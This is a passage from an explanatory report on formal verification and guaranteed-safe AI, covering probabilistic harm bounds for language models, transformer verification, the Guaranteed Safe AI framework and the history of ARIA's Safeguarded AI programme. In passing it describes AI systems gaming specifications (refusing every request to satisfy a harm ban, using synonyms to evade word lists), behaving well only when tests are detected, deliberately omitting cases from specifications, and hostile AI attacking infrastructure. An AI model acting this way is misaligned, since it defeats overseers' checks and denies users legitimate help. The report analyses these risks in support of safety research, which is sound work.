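| The goal is one fixed state | Each request brings its own goal | Kind, though some safety proofs need no goal |
| Engineers know the system's equations | The model's own equations are available, but nobody has equations for its users | Kind |
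| States fill a box with two to eight dimensions | Possible texts are astronomically many, and similar texts can have opposite meanings | Mostly scale |
| Checking one step covers the whole future | This works for simple rules, but harm in general has no known counterpart to a Lyapunov function | Kind |
| The networks are small | Billions of weights in many layers | Scale |

### The specification and the goal

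The Lyapunov condition fits in one line because "reach this state and stay there" fully specifies what we want a pendulum to do. For a language model, the obvious requirement is that it never produces a harmful response, but *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. It instead uses an oracle, a fixed program that accepts or rejects each finished response, and its guarantees hold relative to that program.

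*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) allows the oracle that judges whether a response is harmful to be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. In three of the paper's tests, it was a list of three terms. A response that contains one of them counts as harmful even if most of it is a warning, while a response that conveys the same information in other words passes. A classifier may catch more paraphrases, but it is also a neural network, and nobody has a specification for verifying it, so a proof that relies on it shows only that the classifier accepts the language model's responses.

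The difficulty comes more from the open-ended task than from the language model. Sorting a list, for example, has a one-line specification that applies to any program, including a language model.

Not every proof needs a fixed goal. A stability proof does, because V has to be zero somewhere, but a proof can instead show that a system never enters a bad set of states. Nazeri and colleagues define harm in this way. Once a response has become harmful, no later words make it harmless, just as a robot that has hit an obstacle can't undo the collision. The designer still has to define the bad set.

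### Dynamics

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. On its own, it meets the condition of known dynamics better than a real pendulum does, because it has no friction or wind to estimate. Its state is the text so far, each step adds one token, and anyone who has the weights can compute the probabilities.

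The equations used in control have no equivalent for what people do with a model's text. A designer can avoid modelling what users type by proving the property for every possible input, much as a controller's proof covers every starting state in its region, but this doesn't help with what users do with the answer. The same explanation of how a lock works may reach a locksmith or a burglar, and no equation predicts which of them is asking or what they will do next.

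Control engineers deal with imperfect equations by measuring how large the error can be and proving the property for every error up to that size. People's reactions to a model's output have no comparable limit, and a proof that had to allow for everything a reader might do would rule out almost any useful answer. This is less of a problem for an agent confined to a test computer with no network connection, where the main difficulty is scale, because the agent's whole environment is software that someone could in principle include in the proof.

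### The space of texts

GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 4 × 10³⁷ different eight-token inputs. Although a drone's box contains infinitely many states, a verifier can check a whole patch of them in one calculation because the controller and the physics behave similarly at nearby states. Texts are harder to group this way because changing a single token, such as replacing "always" with "never", can reverse an instruction's meaning.

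Researchers often get around this by working with embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let every number in a prompt's embeddings vary slightly and tried to certify that GPT-2's most likely next token stayed the same. By their calibration, the allowed variation was 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest single-token swap, so the range they tested contains no real text except the prompt itself.

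They built a more meaningful region for BERT-tiny, a much smaller model that they used to label sentences as positive or negative. The region covers five paraphrases of a sentence and everything between them. They tried to certify a modest property, that an attention head (a component that sets how much each token draws on the others) keeps giving the most weight to the same token. Depending on the set of paraphrases, they certified this in 43% to 57% of cases for one head and in 0% to 57% for the other.

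A more ambitious approach would describe large sets of texts compactly. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes using known correspondences between kinds of transformer and simpler models of computation, such as the automaton, a machine with a list of states and rules for moving between them as it reads. A small automaton can describe infinitely many texts, so a proof about it can cover all of them. The difficulty is showing that a trained transformer corresponds to an automaton closely enough for the proof to apply to the transformer.

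### Long responses without a Lyapunov function

Because V falls at every step, a verifier can check one step and draw a conclusion about the whole future. An agent's designer can do the same for some simple rules. If an agent may spend at most $100, the designer can use its running total in place of V and check each purchase with one comparison. No such function is available for harm in general, and without a definition of harm, nobody could prove that a proposed function rules it out.

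Researchers instead explore the possible responses as branches of a tree. Suppose a program by Wadhwa and colleagues finds that a model gives a probability of 0.7 to a response that the oracle accepts, 0.2 to one that it rejects, and 0.1 to partial responses that the program hasn't yet explored. The probability of an acceptable response then lies between 0.7 and 0.8. To narrow that range, the program runs the model on the most likely partial response, which divides its probability among longer ones, and repeats. The limits are valid whenever the program stops. The team also proved that expanding partial responses in any other order can't resolve every response above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model.

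They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic language. The program certified up to 7.6 times more prompts as risky than a sampling-based verifier with the same budget. They also applied it to prompts sampled from a collection of adversarial instructions. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of that collection was risky on every task and for every model.

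Proving that a prompt is risky is much easier than proving that it is safe. Suppose a prompt counts as safe when the model has at least a 99% chance of giving an acceptable response. The verifier can declare the prompt risky once it has found unacceptable responses whose probabilities add up to more than 1%. To declare it safe, the verifier has to find acceptable responses whose probabilities add up to at least 99%, which is hard when responses are long because the probability is divided among so many of them. If the most likely token has a probability of 90% at each of 128 steps, the response made up of those tokens has a probability of only about 1.4 in a million.

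Nazeri and colleagues look only for harmful branches. Their program compares the network's internal activity on harmful and harmless sample responses, uses the difference to decide which branches to explore first, and adds up the probability of the harmful ones it finds. The sum is a valid lower limit on the probability of harm even if the search goes badly, since unexplored branches can only add to it. In one test on a Llama model with three billion weights, the lower limit was about 6 in 10 million, while sampling with the same budget found no harmful response. The upper limit from sampling was about 5%, with 95% confidence, so the true probability could lie almost anywhere between the two limits. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that a lower limit on harm can show that a model is unsafe but can't show that it is safe.

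### What verifiers can prove about transformers

Network size is less of a barrier to verification than one might expect. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports certified bounds for a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 units, over a billion weights in total. The calculation took about 27 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor, or half that on each of two.

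Deeper networks are harder to divide between processors in the same way. To do it, Vorobyov and Ilyushin took some of the intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic. This shifted the final bounds by up to about 6 on a network with two divided sections and by almost 800 on one with three, which would make the bounds useless for most proofs. A second method leaves the bounds unchanged, but it reduced peak memory by only 34% to 39%.

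Transformers add the difficulty of attention, in which each token takes a weighted average of values from the others. The model computes a score for each token, exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. This operation is called softmax, and it makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, and each exponentiated score can be anywhere from 1 to 2. Each weight then ranges from 0.2 to 0.5. A verifier that treats the weights separately gets a lower bound on the average of

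0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6.

No possible weights reach that bound, because the first weight would have to be 0.6 for the weights to sum to 1, and it can't exceed 0.5. The true minimum is 0.75, which occurs when the first exponentiated score is 2 and the others are 1.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that the minimum can always be reached by giving the highest scores to the tokens with the lowest values and the lowest scores to the rest. For K tokens, a verifier therefore needs to compare only K + 1 cases instead of 2ᴷ. On a small model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, this raised the share of certified images from 20.3% to 77.8% at ε = 0.03. The gain was smaller on a complete transformer block (GPT-2 small stacks twelve) that classifies small pictures of clothing. At ε = 0.02, its certified accuracy rose from 5.6% to 14.0%, although it labelled 70.8% of the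 unaltered pictures correctly.

For GPT-2 small, Zhang and colleagues certified the next token for 20 of 50 prompts, or 45 when they considered only the 20 most likely tokens. They know of no earlier end-to-end verification of a language model this large, but the result is weaker than the proofs for controllers because it relies on an unproven error bound. Their method replaces the network with a linear approximation and bounds the error using an estimate from samples, doubled for safety. They found no counterexample to this bound in 450 cases. On a small synthetic transformer, the bound they could prove was at least 75 times larger than the estimate, so a strict proof for GPT-2 would probably succeed much less often.

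The time required also rises steeply with model size. For one property of attention in the second layer, it went from about 22 seconds per prompt on GPT-2 small to about 45 minutes on GPT-2 medium, which is only three times as large.

| Work | Models | What it certifies | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | Image classifiers with one transformer block | Small pixel changes don't alter a correct label | 14.0% of clothing pictures at ε = 0.02 | 0.03–0.07 s per case on selected small attention blocks |
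| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 124 million weights | Tiny embedding changes don't alter the next token | 40% of prompts, using a sampled error estimate | About 18 s per prompt |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Phi-4 and Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights | A lower limit on the chance of a harmful response to one prompt | At most about 1 in a million in the reported tests | About an hour per experiment on one graphics processor |
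| Wadhwa and colleagues | Five models with 4 to 70 billion weights | Lower and upper limits on the chance of an acceptable response to one prompt | Up to 7.6 times more prompts certified as risky than with sampling | Fewer runs of the model than sampling |

The models get larger down the table because the later methods don't try to bound what happens inside the network. They run the model on one specific prompt and read its probabilities, so their results don't cover other prompts. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi observe that guarantees for large language models generally concern wrappers, distributions, tests or records of actions rather than the network's worst case.

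Proofs about the network itself are still missing because of scale. "The next token stays the same for every input in this set" is an exact statement, and the undecidability results for idealized transformers don't apply to a model with fixed precision and a limited text length. Training language models for verifiability might make such proofs easier, as it did for controllers. But Wadhwa and colleagues chose to verify finished models partly because building in safety through design or training can significantly reduce a model's capabilities. Certified image classifiers lose accuracy, which suggests that this concern is serious.

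### Passing the proof and missing the purpose

Training can satisfy a specification by narrowing where the specification applies. In the control experiments, the Lyapunov condition applies only inside the certified region, so Shi and colleagues had to add a loss term to stop training from satisfying the condition by shrinking that region to almost nothing.

A system can satisfy any rule of the form "whenever A, then B" by avoiding A. If a model's answers must be correct whenever it reports high confidence, the model can stop reporting high confidence. If every action an agent takes must be on an approved list, the agent can comply by doing nothing. A model that refuses every request satisfies a ban on harmful responses. Similarly, an image classifier that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust but mostly wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, which counts only predictions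 that are both correct and provably robust.

Gaps in a specification are a worse problem when designing for verifiability than in a post hoc audit. An auditor checks a network that someone trained for another purpose, so a gap may do little harm. Training against the specification favors whatever way of satisfying it is easiest to learn, which may be to exploit a gap. Suppose a designer trains a model until a verifier can prove that it never uses the words on a forbidden list. The model may learn to avoid the subject or to use synonyms, and the proof is valid either way.

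Total refusal is easy to notice, and an ordinary helpfulness loss would discourage it, much as the region term does in control. Partial failures are harder to notice and discourage, because the harms that a word list or a classifier leaves out can't be counted the way the states in a certified region can. A model can produce these harms and still be helpful on every benchmark.

A proof can also cover a narrower domain than its description suggests. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports verifying a behaviour, closing quotation marks, at the scale of GPT-2. According to its list of limitations, the verified object is a constructed replacement for the model's original mechanism, which remains alongside it. The proof covers only a declared set of prompts, and the paper includes a counterexample from outside that set. These limits don't make the proof wrong, but calling the result "a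 verified circuit in GPT-2" would mislead readers, just as "a verified drone controller" would if the certified region were tiny.

### Can proofs reach the physical world?

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI argue that the gap in kind will remain for a long time, and they make three main objections.

One problem is that proofs apply to mathematical models, which may differ from the world. NASA engineers used a verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool checked that the program was free of certain internal faults, but it did not prove that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about four-fifths of the risk.

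Another objection is that nobody has adequate models of people or biology. The critics argue that to predict how a new virus affects someone, a verifier would need a detailed simulation of the virus and the body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The harm from a misleading chatbot answer is no easier to model, because it depends on where the reader posts the answer and who believes it. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context.

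The critics also doubt that anyone could measure the starting conditions for such a simulation. Scientists who mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At the same level of detail, a whole brain would take more than a million petabytes.

Advocates reply that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify whatever systems they already have. They give the same answer to the argument that no program can verify all other programs. They also say that their proposal requires less than critics assume. It would be enough to prove that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain known pathogens, that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that a chip stops working after a set time. Nobody would have to prove that an arbitrary piece of DNA is harmless.

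This reply answers the objection about missing models well when the property depends mainly on things the designer builds. A proof about logging in needs a model of the software and the chip, but not of the intruder's mind if the proof covers every possible input. The reply can also answer the objection about starting conditions. A Lyapunov proof doesn't require the exact angle of a pendulum, because it covers every state in a region. A designer who can prove a property for a wide range of conditions only has to check whether the system is within that range.

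Designers can't model everything the system affects. One participant in the debate imagines a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database server elsewhere on the internet and triggers an unknown bug. A proof that rules this out would have to cover the code of the server and every other system the program might contact. A designer could cut the program off from all of them, but then it couldn't do its job. Proving that an agent's advice never harms anyone is much harder than proving that one piece of software never triggers a bug in another.

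A verifier needs a model it can compute with, and there isn't one for human behaviour, even if the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary life. Some advocates argue that these laws already provide the missing model, along with the approximations engineers have tested for fluids, materials and electronics. Opponents reply that these approximations are specific to their uses and depend on measurements at each level. In practice, nobody predicts how water freezes by starting from quantum field theory. Better AI theorem provers could make proofs much easier to produce, but someone would still have to provide the model and the specification.

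A proof about any physical system, including the drones in the control experiments, applies to a mathematical model of that system. This limitation matters less where engineers can measure how far the machine departs from its equations and leave a margin. It matters more where an adversary has access to the machine or the customer can't inspect it. A buyer who receives a valid proof about a DNA synthesizer still has to find out whether the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof. The user of a chatbot on a company's servers has no direct way to check whether the running system matches.

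Proofs of the narrower properties also leave some dangers uncovered. A synthesizer that provably refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens may still make a new pathogen. One advocate says he aims to protect infrastructure, such as software, cryptographic keys and the hardware that AI runs on, against attacks by AI systems. That is a much more plausible target for proofs than the behaviour of the AI itself. But another participant objects that a hostile AI could act outside that infrastructure, where the proofs wouldn't apply.

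## What do guaranteed-safe AI proposals ask for, and where do they stand?

Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI want powerful AI systems to have a quantitative safety guarantee before anyone relies on them, much as a certified controller has a proof of stability. They disagree about whether the guarantee should cover a neural network, ordinary code that replaces the network, or the software and machines that an AI system helps to build. A £59 million British research programme initially focused on the network but has since shifted to the things AI builds.

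### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The name and the definition come from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The 17 authors include Sanjit Seshia, who had set out principles for verified AI in 2016, and Clark Barrett, who had helped verify the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that uses three parts:

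- a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings and covers every future effect that matters to the specification;
- a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable and how much risk society will tolerate, ideally after collective deliberation;
- a verifier, which provides the guarantee that the system meets the specification within that world model.

A certified drone controller has simple versions of all three. Its world model is the drone's equations of motion, its specification is that the drone reaches its hovering position, and its verifier is α,β-CROWN. It still wouldn't qualify for use outdoors, because the equations leave out wind. Where the surroundings are too complicated to describe exactly, Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to allow for more than can really happen, so that it errs on the side of caution.

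The guarantee can be a formal proof that covers all inputs, or a sound upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. When neither is available, the definition also allows an estimate of that limit that would converge with unlimited computation. This is a large concession, because the estimate may still be far off when someone has to decide whether to deploy the system. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and write that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. The last column of this table adds the closest match from the methods described in earlier sections.

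| Level | What the verifier does | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee | – |
| 1–3 | Runs tests, from improvised ones to randomized templates | Simulating a million drone trajectories |
| 4–5 | Hunts for failures, at level 5 with access to the system's internal states | Gradient search for counterexamples |
| 6–7 | Samples or searches so that it would cover every input given unlimited time | The same search, restarted from random states for ever |
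| 8 | Also computes how much it has not yet covered | Wadhwa and colleagues' tally of unexplored responses |
| 9 | Proves a limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero | α,β-CROWN's proofs for controllers |
| 10 | Produces a proof short enough for people to read and check | The two-dimensional example worked by hand |

World models have their own scale, from 0 to 5. At level 0, the only assumptions about the world are those implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a simulator that nobody can inspect, level 2 is a learned causal model that people can test against published science, level 3 is a model that experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model with a proof that it agrees with the laws of physics. A guarantee at level 5 holds in every possible world, so it needs no model. Engineers can write a good model for an aircraft controller by hand, but for a system that deals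 with an economy or an ecosystem, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to write much of the model, preferably as programs that people can read.

Even a good model limits what a proof is worth. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a confidence of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

that the real system behaves as proved. The simulated drones take 100 steps a second, or 360,000 in an hour. With an error rate of one in a million steps, the confidence for an hour's flight is only about 70%. To reach 99%, the rate would have to be about one in 36 million. The formula is pessimistic because many errors in a model are harmless, but it shows why long-running systems need either very accurate models or frequent new checks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the second option too: a system could have permission to run for a fixed time and then shut down safely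 unless it passes verification again.

People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues would give the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and require the AI system to be safe under all of those behaviours. This suits a car that has to keep its distance however hard the driver in front brakes, but it is less helpful for a chatbot, because almost any useful answer could help some reader do harm.

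They also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But this shows at most that the AI has such a model, perhaps in weights that nobody can audit. They themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate. Their better reply is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

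### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests find faults, but they argue that passing tests establishes little about how a system will behave in new situations or against clever opponents. Testers spent several months on ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

A self-driving car's test record may not predict its safety in new situations. Suppose the car covers a million miles without the test driver having to intervene. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, although the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below three per million. Both figures assume that driving conditions stay the same. Once other drivers get used to the car, they may drive more aggressively around it, and the test miles would then no longer represent the conditions it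 faces.

A highly capable system could undermine its own tests. It might behave well only when it detects features unique to tests, and its widespread use would create circumstances that no tester had seen. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect that systems will need guarantees based on an explicit world model if they can substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or act with some autonomy.

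A proof would not have protected the car either if its world model had described last year's drivers. But the assumption about drivers appears in the model, where a regulator can dispute it beforehand and a monitor in the car can check it on the road. The proof also covers the rare cases and deliberate attacks that random tests miss, as long as they fall within the model. The argument therefore shows that tests alone can't support high confidence in such systems, but it leaves open whether anyone can build the world models that would do better.

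The paper's comparison with bridges has a similar gap. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. That is good evidence that theory helps, but civil engineers reduced failures with calculations and generous safety margins, not machine-checked proofs.

### What the framework takes from neural control

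The definition doesn't require anyone to design a network for verifiability. Dalrymple and colleagues say they are agnostic about how developers produce the AI system. A network trained without proofs in mind qualifies if a verifier succeeds on it. The paper's main text doesn't mention Lyapunov functions, and it uses control mostly as evidence that engineers routinely write safety specifications for machines.

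Their practical advice on verifiers focuses much more on design. They call it crucial to integrate formal methods into neural network training, and they recommend simplified models of AI components that verifiers can analyse more easily. They also want to split a proof about a whole system into proofs about its parts, with a contract at each boundary. For example, a contract might require a car's vision system to report distances to within a metre, and its planner to stay safe whenever the vision system does so. Tools would have to infer many of these contracts, because some learned parts have no formal specification.

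One of the paper's examples applies these ideas to a self-driving car. The specification is a rulebook that ranks rules by priority, so the car can break a minor traffic rule when necessary to avoid a collision. The world model is a collection of driving scenarios. It describes the car's other components, the road, the weather, and the people and vehicles nearby, partly with probabilities and partly with models learned from data. Neural networks handle perception, prediction, planning and control. While the car drives, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If those assumptions are about to fail, a backup system takes over, with fewer rules to satisfy and weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

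The backup is essential because a car on a motorway can't just switch itself off. But the example lists the parts of a solution and gives no proof. Someone would still have to show that the vision network meets its contract in fog, and that the monitors detect a broken assumption early enough to act on it. The other examples range from translating computer code to giving medical advice. The medical adviser's world model would be "a model of the human body", which critics of these proposals say nobody can build.

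### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim

Two of the paper's authors had already made a bolder case. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. However intelligent a system becomes, it can't prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.
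2. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it was hard. A checker for the proof language MetaMath takes 300 lines of Python.
3. People can therefore demand a safety proof from a system they don't trust, and refuse to run anything that lacks one.
4. If no proof of safety exists, a malicious AGI will very likely find the weakness and exploit it.

One guaranteed-safe AI proposal would extend proof-carrying code from programs to physical machines. In its example, a terrorist group uses an AGI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. Under the proposal, the design software, the chips that run it, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each operate only with a safety proof.

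The first two steps are right about mathematics, though a proof about a chip applies to the real chip only as far as the description of it is accurate. If "guarantee" means "proof", the claim to be the only path is nearly true by definition, but it doesn't follow that systems without a proof are unsafe. Step 4 comes closest to arguing that they are, but evidence from neural control points the other way. In simulation, Yang and colleagues' lidar controller worked far beyond the small region that its proof covered. A missing proof often reflects loose bounds or a badly chosen certificate, but it is still a reason for caution when an intelligent opponent is searching for a case where the system fails.

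Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the provable systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, a view they call controversial. They think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify. They propose using neural networks to discover algorithms and knowledge, then using AI tools to turn these into ordinary code with a proof attached. The certified controllers show that some small networks can be verified, but the attempts to verify GPT-2 support their pessimism about larger ones. Their alternative depends on how much of a network's skill survives the conversion to code. VIPER managed the conversion for a cart-pole and a toy version of Pong, which are much simpler than the tasks language models perform.

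### Guards around a component that nobody trusts

Engineers who assess safety-critical computer systems have an older approach. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue that confidence in a critical component requires a nearly complete understanding of its behaviour, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would trust the learned component as little as possible and guard it with layers of simpler systems. Some of these would be conventional software that engineers can assure by established methods. For example, a learned planner might propose a robot's next move, and a short verified program might block any move that ends too close to a wall.

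The veto works only if the guard has the wall's correct location. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that in many physical systems, such as self-driving cars, a guard can't detect its surroundings without machine learning, so some trust in learned parts is still necessary. One way to reduce it is to use several different perception systems. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if two redundant components each fail once in n cases, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in n² cases. A camera and a lidar that each miss one obstacle in 1,000 would then both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if fog and similar conditions cause the lidar to miss a tenth of the obstacles that the camera misses, the rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

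In this approach, engineers design a verifiable system around a network that may not be verifiable itself. They can therefore use a network that somebody else trained, and they give up some of its performance only when a guard intervenes. Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors, backups and several layers of defence, so they differ from Bloomfield and Rushby partly in emphasis. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to prove that an AI system is safe in a detailed model of the world, while Bloomfield and Rushby would base the proof on parts that engineers already understand.

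### The first plan for Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research, took up the idea in 2024. The director of its Safeguarded AI programme was David Dalrymple, the lead author of the framework paper. The programme's founding document, by Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only after a proof:

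1. Frontier models (the most capable general AI systems) help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a safety specification. People audit every change.
2. A training loop similar to reinforcement learning turns a copy of a frontier model into a network that is easier to verify, for example by removing weights or training a smaller network to imitate it.
3. Another adapted frontier model searches for a proof that the network's risk stays below an agreed limit, for every plausible starting condition.
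4. A proof checker, itself formally verified, checks the result. The network goes into use only if the proof is valid.

Step 2 is design for verifiability on a far larger scale than a drone controller. Dalrymple proposed several methods for it, including counterexample-guided training, the method Yang and colleagues used.

Another is to build a fast verifier into the finished system, in what he calls a black-box simplex architecture. Before each action, the verifier checks that a backup controller could very likely still bring the system to safety after it. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the previous check has shown that it can very likely recover from the current state. As with a Lyapunov function, checking each step is enough to draw a conclusion about the whole run. The network that proposes the actions can be completely opaque, which makes this version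 similar to Bloomfield and Rushby's guards.

The thesis also gives a sample specification: the probability that someone comes to harm under the AI controller, and would not have if the controller had done nothing, must be less than 1 in 10,000. This is precise apart from the word "harm", which the world model has to define. A controller that does nothing satisfies this specification, so the gatekeeper also needs a specification of success at the task.

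Dalrymple divided the work into technical areas. TA1 would build the languages and proof checker, TA2 would do the machine learning, and TA3 would apply the results. ARIA planned a single £18 million grant for TA2, almost a third of the programme's budget. TA2 was supposed to produce a learned controller for a complex simulated system, with verified limits on its risk. The controller was also meant to perform better and cope better with adverse events than uncertified controllers. This would have directly tested whether the results for pendulums and small drones extend to economically important systems.

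The criteria for applications favoured problems that resemble control. The system had to be understood and predictable in principle, and an existing controller or predictor had to be available for comparison. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams began preliminary work on applications. One Oxford team planned safety specifications and test problems for AI agents that coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. Grid operators had not adopted such agents because the agents lacked safety guarantees.

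Some of the theory was even closer to neural control. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 funded theory projects, including one on supermartingale certificates, which are functions that fall on average, like those Kong and colleagues trained for noisy systems.

Dalrymple's larger hope was that rival developers would agree to use only guaranteed systems until the world was safe enough for unconstrained AI. He argued that they might agree if guaranteed systems could deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI and could make the world that safe within 15 years.

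### Why ARIA stopped the machine-learning track

Applications for the £18 million grant closed on 1 October 2025, and on 28 November ARIA announced that it would not award the grant. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general models would soon gain many of the skills the gatekeeper needed without a dedicated team. He also thought the selection would more likely than not end with no winner. When a colleague suggested ending the selection immediately, he quickly agreed.

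His forecast is plausible for some of those skills, because AI companies have their own reasons to train models that write formal specifications and find proofs. A four-week project has since used AI agents to verify parts of the Signal messaging protocol, with human review at key stages, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*.

The argument is less convincing for step 2 of the gatekeeper. Making a model better at proving theorems doesn't make the model itself easier to verify. Such a model might write and run a certified training program for a small controller, but AI companies have little commercial reason to make their largest networks verifiable. ARIA also cancelled the track before the main work began, so the cancellation isn't evidence about whether certified training would have worked at that scale.

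A few months later, ARIA dropped the next funding call for power grids and other physical systems in favour of cybersecurity, though it let existing projects finish. On its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency explains that it had meant to show a safer way to deploy AI than an open chat interface. That plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, and the assumption proved false. The planned contest between certified and uncertified controllers has therefore lost both its machine-learning team and its next round of applications.

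### Proving what the AI makes

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's new thesis of May 2026, moves the £18 million to building tools for large groups of AI agents. The agents will use them to produce software, chip designs, scientific models and control systems that come with machine-checked proofs. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI instead.

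The labels also changed, so the documents are easy to misread. In the 2024 thesis, TA2 is the machine-learning track that ARIA cancelled. In the 2026 thesis, TA2 is applications, which used to be TA3.

Lyapunov functions are more prominent in the new thesis than in the framework paper. Ammann doubts that anyone can find an explicit proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She proposes a neural (learned) certificate instead, and calls Lyapunov functions "the canonical example". AI would do the hard work of finding the certificate, and a small trusted program would check it. If a check failed, the tools would store the counterexample and use it in the next search, as counterexample-guided training does.

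Ammann writes that checking such a certificate takes far less work than finding it, but the drone experiments show that this isn't automatic. For Yang and colleagues' lidar drone, the proof took far longer than the training. Checking took less time than training only after Shi and colleagues had trained the controller to be easy to check and given the verifier the boxes used in training. α,β-CROWN is also a large program, and one of its libraries has had a bug that let it accept false claims. A verifier could record how it split the region and what bounds it found so that a simpler program could confirm them, but for the lidar drone that record would have billions of entries.

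The new plan changes which system has to meet the conditions that make neural control work. In the first plan, the proof was about a network derived from a frontier model. In the new plan, the frontier model makes a firewall or controller, and the proof is about that product. Nobody has to specify the frontier model's behaviour or bound its outputs, because the checker will accept a valid proof from any source. The product still has to be designed for verifiability, with a specification, a world model and a manageable size, but the AI can choose a design that has them. A certified drone controller is therefore an early example of what general AI could make, rather than a small-scale model of how to make general AI safe.

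However, the guarantee covers only the product. An agent that delivers a provably correct firewall may do something harmful while doing the same job, and the proof would not rule that out. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, and she acknowledges that the benefit of using them depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She also expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit very carefully. If an agent helps write a specification and leaves out an important case, by mistake or deliberately, the checker will still approve a product that meets the specification.

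### Decisions since May 2026

The first test of the new approach is a £20 million funding call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), which ARIA published on 20 May. ARIA offers to fund three to six "blue teams", at about £2.5–3.5 million each, to build security software with machine-checked proofs. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent "red team" attacks it for a week, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing a harder target.

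One suggested target is the program that controls which devices on a private network may connect to each other. The team would have to prove that only authorized devices can reach a given resource, and that this stays true whenever someone adds a device, changes a key or withdraws permission. If the property holds at the start and every permitted change preserves it, it always holds. Lyapunov proofs also rely on checking one step instead of the whole future. Here, the program's code defines the rules for each step.

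ARIA wants a red team because a specification may be incomplete, and the assumptions about attackers or hardware may be wrong. The argument in its call covers only attacks that work by sending data to a machine, not those that deceive employees, tamper with supplies or use physical side channels. The call cites an estimate that the attacks it covers account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks.

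Projects were due to start on 1 September 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* later gave 31 October as the next deadline for blue teams. On its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, which was updated after the first round, ARIA still promises to name the successful applicants "in the coming months" and reports no results from the sprints. The theoretical work still draws on control theory. In April 2026 Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both lead projects on ARIA's theory list, published a paper on combining Lyapunov functions for the parts of a system. This had not been possible for a single drone, because its variables are too tightly linked.

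## Which parts of a large model's work can be built to be checked?

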